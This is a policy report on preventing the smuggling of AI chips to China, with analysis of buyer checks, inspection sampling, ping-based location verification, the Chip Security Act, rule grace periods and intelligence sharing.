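The seller can start by checking the company's electricity supply. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 300 servers need about 3 megawatts, or closer to 4 with cooling, which is more than any ordinary office has. The company should therefore have a contract with a utility or a data centre, which the seller can phone to confirm it. The servers would also fill about 75 racks at four to a rack, so the company should have a lease for a suitable building.

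| Check | What it would expose | How a smuggler could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | A Chinese parent or a director with many shell companies | Pay a local person to hold the shares |
| Site lease | A company with only an office | Rent real space for a short time |
| Power contract | A site that could not run the servers | Use a data centre with spare power |
| Order size against capacity | More servers than the site can hold | Show the same site to several sellers |
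| Source of payment | Money from someone other than the stated user | Pass the money through the front company first |

Checking who paid might have raised questions in the EarthMade case, because the shipping companies that allegedly paid EarthMade are unlikely to use AI servers.

Ownership can be hard to establish. If a Chinese company owns 40 percent of a Singaporean firm and a local person holds the other 60 percent on its behalf, the firm's official parent is in Singapore. BIS has also suspended until 10 January 2027 a broader rule that would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because a company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for the chips.

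A well-funded smuggler could pass the lease and power checks by renting real data centre space. At a rough market price of $150 per kilowatt a month, 3 megawatts would cost about $450,000 a month. Three months would cost about $1.4 million, just over 1 percent of the $120 million that the buyer paid in the real order for 2,400 H100s. Landlords usually want a commitment of several years, but a shell company can sign a long lease and then stop paying. The checks would still help, because the smuggler would have to deal with a landlord who expected the servers to arrive and might notice when they didn't.

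A seller can't tell whether a buyer has shown the same lease to another seller. If a company used one 4-megawatt site to support orders from three distributors, all three could do their checks properly and still sell it a total of 900 servers for a building that could run 300. BIS could spot this if all three had to report the site, which is probably the best argument for mandatory notification.

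If the owner of a real data centre is part of the smuggling scheme, all the paperwork will be in order and the servers may even arrive. Only a check after delivery would show that the servers had since been moved.

### Certificates, licences or trusted buyers?

Under a trusted-buyer scheme, BIS vets a company once, designates it a "validated end user", and then lets it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule included a large scheme of this kind, which offered data centres access to chips in return for security measures, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. It also limited where approved companies could put their chips. A company based in a close ally, for example, had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and other close allies, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one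 country outside that group.

The November rule's exemption for buyers with US headquarters has a similar effect, but BIS does not have to vet them first.

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from every buyer | Buyers who cannot name a plausible site or user; liars, if someone investigates later | Front companies with good paperwork |
| Licences for selected countries | Suspicious buyers in those countries, before shipment | Diversion through other countries; convincing false applications |
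| Trusted buyers | Weak security or hidden owners, during vetting | Approved companies that later change owners or break the rules |

Licensing has a clear advantage over a certificate that stays with the seller, because BIS can compare an application with intelligence and with other applications, and it has no sale to lose by refusing. But licensing officers who see only the documents the seller saw can make the same mistake. They would also need to ask for the lease and the power contract, and sometimes send someone to look at the site.

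Detailed checks on every buyer would also produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders, suppose 20 are fraudulent, and the checks catch 80 percent of those but wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. Sellers would flag 16 fraudulent orders and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged orders would be honest. If all 20 frauds were among 200 orders from new or unusual buyers, checking only those orders would flag the same 16 frauds and just nine honest orders. When fraud is rare, checks can flag more honest orders than fraudulent ones, which is a good reason to ask flagged buyers more questions before refusing a sale.

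It therefore makes sense to require a short certificate from every buyer, and proof of a site and power supply only for large orders or new customers. A German university buying one server could fill in a one-page form, while the Malaysian company would have to explain where it planned to get 3 megawatts of power.

Trusted-buyer status suits large cloud companies, which order too often for officials to examine every shipment closely. Such a company could lose access to chips worth billions of dollars if BIS caught it diverting a few hundred servers. The threat of that loss deters diversion only if BIS is willing to withdraw the status from a major customer of American chipmakers, and if the company's managers know what happens in their own data centres. Even honest new companies would find it harder to qualify, because they have no track record.

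## How can officials check that exported chips stay where they were sent?

When the owner of a real data centre is part of a smuggling scheme, someone has to check on the servers after they arrive. BIS already does this in some cases through end-use checks. In an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explained that BIS also learns of diversions from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies that report themselves. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes.

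US authorities have hidden tracking devices in the packaging of selected AI server shipments, and sometimes inside the servers, according to an August 2025 Reuters report described in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). This works when agents already suspect a buyer and can get to the shipment before it leaves. Current proposals would go further by letting officials check on every exported AI chip.

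### The main methods

| Method | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visit by a US official | The servers are in the building that day | The host government delays the visit, or the operator prepares for it |
| Audit by a private firm | The same, without using BIS's few officers abroad | The auditor wants to please whoever pays |
| Registry of serial numbers | Who should have each chip, and where | An owner moves chips without reporting it |
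| Company attestation | The company has committed itself to a statement about its chips | A smuggler signs a false one |
| Location verification | A working chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | The chip is offline, or someone has copied its secret key |

A registry makes the other methods work much better, although it does not locate chips itself. Without a list of the serial numbers that should be in a building, an inspector can count servers but can't tell whether they are the right ones. The notification rule that Grunewald and Fist proposed would in effect create a registry of large groups of servers.

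A company attestation is a signed statement that the chips are still in place. A dishonest buyer will sign one, just as they will sign an end-user certificate. Engineers also use "attestation" to mean a message that a chip signs electronically to prove its identity. Such a message is much harder to fake than a company's statement.

A video tour is a cheaper substitute for a visit. An auditor can direct an employee around the building by phone and ask to see particular machines. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could stage the tour or use AI to generate the footage.

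### Why inspections should be random and at short notice

An inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and 5 percent of them are missing. If the inspector picks one serial number at random from the registry, there is a 95 percent chance that the chip is there. The chance that two chosen at random are both there is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The chance that 59 are all there is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent, so checking 59 chips gives about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

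The size of the data centre makes very little difference. What matters is the share of chips that are missing:

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling therefore works well for catching an operator who has sold off a large share of the site's chips, but not for catching small thefts. If one server with eight of the 10,000 chips had gone missing, checking 59 chips would have less than a 5 percent chance of revealing it.

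The inspector has to choose the sample carefully, because chips usually leave a building a whole server at a time. Checking 59 chips from eight neighbouring servers therefore provides little more information than checking eight chips. If 5 percent of the servers were missing, that check would have only about a 34 percent chance of finding a gap. The inspector also has to draw serial numbers from the registry and then look for those machines, because a sample taken from the servers in the building cannot include any that are missing. Since labels can be copied, it is safer to switch each server on and read its chips' identifiers electronically.

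An on-site inspection is little help if the operator knows when the inspector is coming and can bring the servers back in time. The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to protect AI chips against diversion, lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, objects that this wording does not require random visits. Nuclear inspectors make both random and scheduled visits.

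Officials have good reason to use both random inspections and a fixed annual visit. If inspectors have a 2 percent chance of visiting a site in any given week, they will come about once a year on average. An operator who removes servers then risks being caught in any week, but there is still a 35 percent chance that no inspector comes for a whole year. A fixed annual visit ensures that the site is checked at least once a year, and an operator who has sold the servers for good cannot produce them that day. An operator who has only lent them out could get them back in time for the fixed visit, but would still risk a random one while they were gone.

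Surprise inspections are hard to arrange abroad. US officials need the host government's permission, and a three-week wait for it may alert the operator well in advance. A private auditor needs only the owner's consent, which a seller can require in the sales contract. To keep auditors from going easy on their clients, BIS could pick the auditor for each visit from an approved list and have exporters pay for the audits through a common fund.

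### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Location verification could check far more chips than inspectors can visit. GPS is a poor fit, because the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and an operator can fake them. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, which people in the field call a ping. The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
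2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server uses a matching public key to confirm which chip signed the reply. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody could have predicted the number.
4. The server stops the clock and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Because the message has to go out and back, the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A quick reply lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald, who helped develop the idea, put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

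Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia just across the strait from Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore. If a chip responds in 4 milliseconds, it can be no more than 400 km away, a range that includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

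Replies take longer than the minimum because cables do not run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip both need time to respond. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. If a bad connection made the chip in Johor take 40 milliseconds to reply, the test could only place it within 4,000 km of the server, which would not rule out Shenzhen. The server would have to try again and use the fastest reply.

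Signals travel faster by radio than through fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious system would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. In the Singapore example, the limit would rise to 600 km, which still excludes China. The choice of speed would matter more near the Chinese border, though even at the speed of fibre, a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from the Chinese city of Nanning, a little over 300 km away.

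CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. An operator could move servers to a warehouse near the local port and still pass the check.

### Silent chips and false replies

A chip can respond to a ping only when it is switched on and connected. IAPS points out that the method therefore provides little information while chips are in transit or storage, when many smugglers divert them. A reseller that sends servers straight on to Shenzhen may never plug them in at the declared address, and the buyer in Shenzhen can keep them off the internet, or at least block the pings.

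The system would therefore identify most smuggled chips by their failure to respond. But many chips that haven't been smuggled don't respond either. Some are broken and some are spares. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and some data centres stay disconnected from the internet for security, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes.

If 40,000 of a million registered chips abroad did not respond to checks, 30,000 for innocent reasons and 10,000 because smugglers had diverted them, officials could not investigate each one. They could, however, sort the chips by buyer. It is probably normal for a cloud company to have 2 percent of its chips offline, but a new company whose 2,400 chips have never responded would warrant a visit.

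CSIS reports that critics worry operators could fool the system with artificial delays or with proxies, which are computers that pass messages along. Both would add time to the reply. A computer in Johor that forwarded each message to a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer, so it could not pass as a nearby chip. Delays could make a chip's position less certain, but they could not make it seem closer than it is.

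The more serious threat is that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key. A computer in Johor could then use the key to answer location checks in 4 milliseconds while the chip was in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

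Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which chips installed together check that the others are still there. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group. That wouldn't be much of an obstacle in the cases described so far, since smugglers often move whole orders.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. If a Chinese company rents computing time on chips in Johor, those chips will still pass a location check. The November 2026 rule on data centres addresses this problem through licences and customer checks. Location verification could help enforce the rule only by confirming that the chips are in the data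 centre named in the licence.

### What CSET found

CSET's September 2026 study is the most thorough assessment of these methods so far. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They judged each method on whether officials could verify the result, how accurate it was, how well it resisted tampering, and whether it could be repeated. Only physical inspections and pings met all four standards, and the other methods were not secure enough.

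The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspections to follow up on leads, and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that helped start the debate, estimated that a basic system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS estimates that the firmware update alone would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, which is trivial for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

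Following up the leads would add to the cost. If an officer abroad costs about $650,000 a year and visits 50 sites, each visit costs $13,000. Visiting 500 suspicious buyers would cost $6.5 million, as much as a mid-sized landmark network. The system's value for money would depend on how well BIS chose which unresponsive chips to investigate.

CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money getting around it. Feldgoise said these costs could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know how much. CSET also warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks the debate has neglected.

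The leads could be valuable even if they came too late to stop a shipment. EarthMade allegedly shipped about 40 orders in 2023 and 2024, or one every 18 days if they were evenly spaced. If BIS had noticed 60 days after the first order that the chips in it had never checked in, four orders would already have gone out, but BIS could have stopped the other 36 by acting immediately.

Real investigations are slower than that, and a smuggler who knew about the system would use a new company for each order. But each new company would have to pass the seller's checks, and sellers could refuse to ship a second order until the chips from the first had responded to a location check.

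CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. That could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest when its own customers failed the test. Each company would choose its own method at first, and BIS could later require whichever worked best.

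### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The revised version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

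The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and explicitly includes on-site audits and inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company attestations and pings.

Supporters disagree about who would choose the verification method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose, while Rehman thinks the choice would belong to the Commerce Department. The wording quoted from the bill supports Rehman, since it directs the Commerce Secretary to impose the requirement, but the Secretary could write a rule that gives companies a choice. The law's usefulness would depend largely on which methods the rule accepted. A signed statement from the buyer would add little to an end-user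 certificate, but mandatory pings or surprise audits would be a real obstacle to smugglers.

The duty to report may matter more than the choice of mechanism. The 2025 bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March 2026 version would require them to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted, even if they had no proof of wrongdoing. If 2,400 chips never responded, that alone would require a report. The duty would also cover signs that someone had disabled or spoofed the mechanism.

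Several provisions became weaker between the two versions. The Commerce Department would have longer to act. After studying more advanced mechanisms, it "may" require them, whereas the 2025 text used "shall". The department would be allowed but not required to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. This is a weakness because random sampling and pings both depend on knowing where each chip should be.

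The bill does not allow officials to switch chips off. It does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area. The group also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. That is true of the basic requirement, but the optional record would give the government much the same information.

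The NDAA negotiators reportedly changed the bill only slightly, so in early December the March version was still the best guide to what might become law.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said something different to him in technical discussions. Their reaction, he said, was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

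The association's claim is hard to defend for the bill as a whole, because companies could comply through on-site audits, and auditors have long counted equipment in buildings. Audits would also cover data centres that stay offline. The claim makes more sense for pings, because no government has run a ping system against smugglers trying to defeat it, and smaller chip companies may be less prepared than Nvidia.

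CSIS raised a related objection to the 2025 version, which allowed six months even though major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. CSIS recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, first review whether the technology works. The March 2026 version allows more time, and a ping system that needs only new software or firmware would not have to wait for a new chip. CSIS also warns that making chips "call home" could give hackers a way in. An outside review could test for that risk before BIS required the feature.

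Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is the best evidence that basic location checks are possible. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, and customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

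This is a substantial change, but the tool's reach is limited. The 100,000 chips are fewer than the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers took to China in 2024 alone. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. It also says the tool relies on electronic attestation, which Nvidia says it supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would leave out the H100s and H200s already in use, which officials would have to check in person. A shell company that resells servers without running them might not count as a neocloud.

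Nvidia distinguishes tracking chips from controlling them, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has commercial reasons to insist on this. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. With Fleet Intelligence, it presents location checks as something customers do to show that they are following the rules.

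Nvidia had softened its tone by 3 December, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. "No company alone can stop smuggling", he wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He promised to share information with the government but did not endorse the Chip Security Act in the statement.

The Act would not require a kill switch, which Nvidia opposes, but Foster's next proposal might. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and a system would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip that never connected would then be less useful to its buyer, whereas under the Act it would only be suspicious.

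## Would shorter grace periods leave less room for evasion?

A buyer suspected of smuggling can keep ordering servers while BIS waits for permission to inspect those the buyer already has. Buyers also gain time when BIS announces a rule weeks before it takes effect, or when Congress gives the Commerce Department a year to impose a new requirement. Shortening any of these periods would give smugglers less time, though the formal deadline isn't always the main cause of delay.

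### How long can a buyer put off an inspection?

BIS set deadlines for end-use checks in October 2022. China's commerce ministry had long restricted the checks and sometimes gave officials only half a day to finish one, according to a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

Under the 2022 policy, a check must take place within 60 days of BIS's request. If it doesn't, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. If the host government is to blame, BIS waits another 60 days before moving to put the company on the Entity List, according to Akin's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. According to JD Supra, a missed deadline only starts the listing process, so the listing can come later.

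A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but sellers can't use licence exceptions for it and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence (BIS, 2022). A shell company will sign the statement. The Entity List is a much bigger obstacle because it imposes a licence requirement, but adding a company takes a majority vote of officials from several departments.

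Suppose BIS asks to inspect a reseller in a country where AI chips need no licence, and the host government never arranges the visit. The reseller receives 27 servers, containing 216 chips, every 18 days, roughly the pace of EarthMade's alleged shipments. Suppose also that BIS needs 15 days to complete an Unverified List entry and 30 to complete an Entity List entry.

| | 60-day deadlines | 20-day deadlines |
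|---|---|---|
| BIS requests a check | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First deadline passes | Day 60 | Day 20 |
| Reseller goes on the Unverified List | Day 75 | Day 35 |
| Second deadline passes | Day 135 | Day 55 |
| Reseller goes on the Entity List | Day 165 | Day 85 |
| Orders shipped by then | 9 | 4 |
| Chips shipped by then | 1,944 | 864 |

The shorter deadlines would stop five orders, worth about $38 million at the price in the EarthMade indictment. With the 60-day deadlines, five of the nine orders would ship after BIS had publicly named the reseller as unverified. In practice, some sellers would refuse to supply the reseller after BIS named it, and a careful smuggler would already have switched to a new company.

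Some evidence suggests that the deadlines made inspections easier in China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said in December 2022 that he had seen a "change in attitude" from the commerce ministry. But the Chinese government had important companies to protect, as BIS had just put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker YMTC. Malaysia's government has much less reason to speed up an inspection to protect a three-month-old reseller.

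BIS can also take far longer to act than its deadlines suggest. From 2018 to 2024 it added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average, but it added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). The pause coincided with a trade truce between the United States and China. A reseller that missed both inspection deadlines during those months would not have gone on the list.

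Even a completed inspection may not lead to quick action. US and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it, but BIS did not list the company until November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A shorter inspection deadline would not have reduced that 17-month delay. The House bill to speed up Entity List decisions might save more time.

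### Buying ahead of a new rule

BIS has varied widely in how much warning it gives before a chip rule takes effect.

| Rule | Announced | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | In stages on 7, 12 and 21 October |
| Expanded chip controls | 17 October 2023 | Planned for 17 November, but 23 October for Nvidia's main AI chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Compliance due on 15 May, but BIS dropped the rule on 13 May |
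| Remote access and five-country rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November |

HSF Kramer (2022) gives the dates for the first controls, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg the planned start of the 2023 rule.

The 2023 rule offers the best evidence that buyers and sellers use the warning period. In October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for the year and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November. Then, more than three weeks before that date, US officials told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main data centre chips applied immediately.

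Chinese companies had started stockpiling chips before new controls were announced. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion worth was for delivery that year. Tencent said in November that it had enough chips to develop at least two more generations of its main AI model. BIS can remove the gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it, but it can't stop buyers from guessing what is coming. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, yet *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls it "long-awaited", so some buyers probably ordered early.

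Stockpiling chips during a grace period is legal and may temporarily reduce demand for smuggled ones. But this does little to further the aim of the controls, because a chip imported legally on the last permitted day is as useful to a Chinese developer as one smuggled in a week later.

A long warning period also gives opponents time to get a rule withdrawn. Companies had about four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, which came out a week before President Trump took office. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. Anyone who thought the rule was a mistake would count the withdrawal as a benefit of the long warning period.

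### Goods already on their way

A rule that takes effect immediately can apply to goods already in transit. BIS therefore often includes a savings clause, which lets those goods continue under the old rules for a limited time.

The clause that accompanied the October 2022 Unverified List additions was fairly narrow. It covered goods under an actual order that were on a dock for loading, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port on 7 October, so a buyer who had only signed a contract could not use it. The goods had to leave by 7 November.

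That distinction makes a savings clause harder to abuse. If BIS protected every contract signed before a rule, a smuggler could order a year's supply as soon as rumours began, or backdate a contract. Airlines and port operators also keep their own records of when cargo arrived, so a smuggler who falsely claimed that servers were on the dock would need their help or a forged document, which officials could check. Even so, 30 days is generous for servers that travel by air and could get from Taiwan to Southeast Asia the same day.

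The November 2026 rule, which requires licences for five more countries and for data centres that serve large Chinese customers, has a similar 30-day clause. The clause covers shipments already under way on 19 November if they meet certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, BIS may restrict their future purchases. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

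Ninety days is also long enough for a customer to do a lot of computing. In that time, a data centre with 2,300 Blackwell chips running continuously, about as many as INF Tech arranged to use in Indonesia, could provide almost 5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on weaker H800s to train V3, its leading model of late 2024. A shorter period would have limited this, but operators need time to trace who owns their customers, and an abrupt cut-off would have interrupted lawful work. BIS could have let existing services continue for 90 days while barring operators from adding capacity for those customers.

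### A rule that took effect and then stopped

BIS's affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day BIS announced it. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. In the announcement, Kessler said that loopholes had undermined national security "for too long".

The rule was in force for six weeks. The Trump administration suspended it for a year from 10 November in exchange for China pausing its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

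Companies that the rule would cover have therefore had 14 months' notice. Koren and Spicher estimate that there are about 20,000 of them in China alone. In that time, a listed company could buy unrestricted goods through a subsidiary, or cut its stake in the subsidiary to 49 percent by selling shares to an unlisted partner. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies already need a licence for AI chips, so for those chips the suspension matters more when the listed company is based in Southeast Asia, because BIS currently has to name that company's local subsidiaries one by one.

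A shorter grace period would not have prevented any of this. Former BIS officials had warned in July 2025 that trade talks with China could delay the rule (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The immediate start date gave the United States a concession to offer, and once it made that concession, companies had longer to adapt than an ordinary transition period would have given them.

### The Chip Security Act's deadlines

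The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department time to write rules before exporters had to do anything. The House committee's version allows twice as much time for several steps as the original bill did, according to Rehman.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic way to detect diversion | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Require reports of possible diversion | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
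| Finish studying more advanced methods | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |

The department would then have up to two more years to require the advanced methods, if it chose to. If the bill became law in late December 2026, exporters might not have to use basic methods until December 2027, or advanced ones until about the end of 2030.

If smuggling continued at Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024, smugglers would move about 71,000 chips during the extra six months allowed for basic methods. That is an upper limit on the extension's effect, since the methods would detect only some diversions. The requirement would also apply when someone re-exported an older chip or transferred it within a foreign country, so a lawful reseller would eventually have to secure chips sold during the gap.

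The need to redesign chips might justify a long wait for the advanced methods, but not for the basic ones, which only have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The department would spend the first year consulting three other departments, defining what counts as a failed check, and writing the rule.

These deadlines are maximums. Rehman urges the department to act sooner, but it might also act later. BIS first issued its rules for chip factories in January 2025. In April 2026, it gave chip designers until 31 December to apply for approved status under those rules, and applicants may then count as authorised for another 180 days.

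### What could go wrong if officials hurry

The chip industry's case for more time is strongest when a rule requires sellers to find out something new. Ordinary screening software compares a customer's name with a government list. The affiliates rule required sellers to work out who owned each customer, which Matthew Borman, a former BIS official, called "quite a dramatic expansion" of their duties. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to delay the rule and answer questions about how to comply (SIA 2025). Its members had a commercial interest in delay, but a seller that doesn't understand a rule is more likely to miss the customers it targets.

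A distributor that has already paid for servers to fill a contract may also be unable to deliver them or get its money back. BIS can address this with a narrow exemption. When it issued the October 2022 chip controls, it temporarily allowed some manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere, while the main restrictions went ahead.

A hasty addition to the Entity List is harder to reverse than to make. The committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it, so one department can keep a mistaken entry in place. Removal from the Unverified List is easier because a single BIS official decides. BIS took nine Chinese companies off that list in October 2022 after verifying them.

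The inspection policy can also punish a company for its government's behaviour. Wilson Sonsini points out that the restrictions escalate whether the company or the host government prevented the check. If a government's legal procedures normally take three weeks, a 20-day deadline would put honest companies on the Unverified List even if everyone cooperated.

BIS could avoid much of this problem by stopping deliveries while it waits for an inspection. Its rules let it tell an exporter that sales to a particular company need a licence, without first listing that company publicly. In the earlier example, a notice to every likely seller on day 0 could stop all nine orders. If only one seller received it, the reseller could order from another. In the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule, most buyers already need a licence, so BIS can hold the application until the inspection is done.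 A buyer that stalls then gets no chips, so it has a reason to press its government for a quick inspection.

A three-week wait would cost an honest buyer about $218,000, or roughly 3 percent of the price of the servers, if each of the 216 chips in an order would have earned $2 an hour in rent. Each further day that BIS took to send an inspector would add about $10,000.

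## What would more sharing of intelligence add?

BIS will hold up a reseller's licence or ask to inspect its servers only if it has some reason for suspicion. Often that reason exists, but somebody else has it. For the three-month-old Malaysian company that ordered 300 servers, the pieces might be spread out like this:

| Who | What they may know | Why BIS may not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Which Chinese company is the real customer | Sharing could expose their source |
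| Customs agencies | What was in the crates, according to the shipper, and where they went next | Foreign agencies hold the later records |
| Banks | Who supplied the money | They see payments but often not the goods |
| Freight forwarders | The real delivery address | The smuggler is a paying customer |
| Nvidia and server builders | Serial numbers, and where requests for repairs come from | They have little incentive to investigate buyers |
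| Cloud providers | Who rents computing time | US privacy law limits what they can tell the government |
| Allied governments | Company, tax and electricity records | They may require a formal request |

Most of these facts look innocent on their own. A payment from Hong Kong and a new company with a rented office are both ordinary, but they become suspicious when someone considers them alongside an intercepted message from a broker in Shenzhen.

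### The case for acting before shipment

In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025), former US intelligence officer Christian Chung argues that the government mostly investigates violations after they happen. BIS has a unit that reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, but much of the intelligence it gets arrives in one-off emails, briefing books and calls. Investigators on a big case also borrow intelligence staff, who leave when the case ends. Chung wants the agencies to track shell companies and smuggling routes continuously, so that BIS can refuse a licence or warn a seller before the servers ship.

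The cheapest of Chung's proposals is to place about ten analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies inside BIS. Agency heads could arrange this by written agreement, without a new law or budget. The analysts would need secure rooms and classified computers, and BIS has too few of both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend some until Congress paid for permanent ones.

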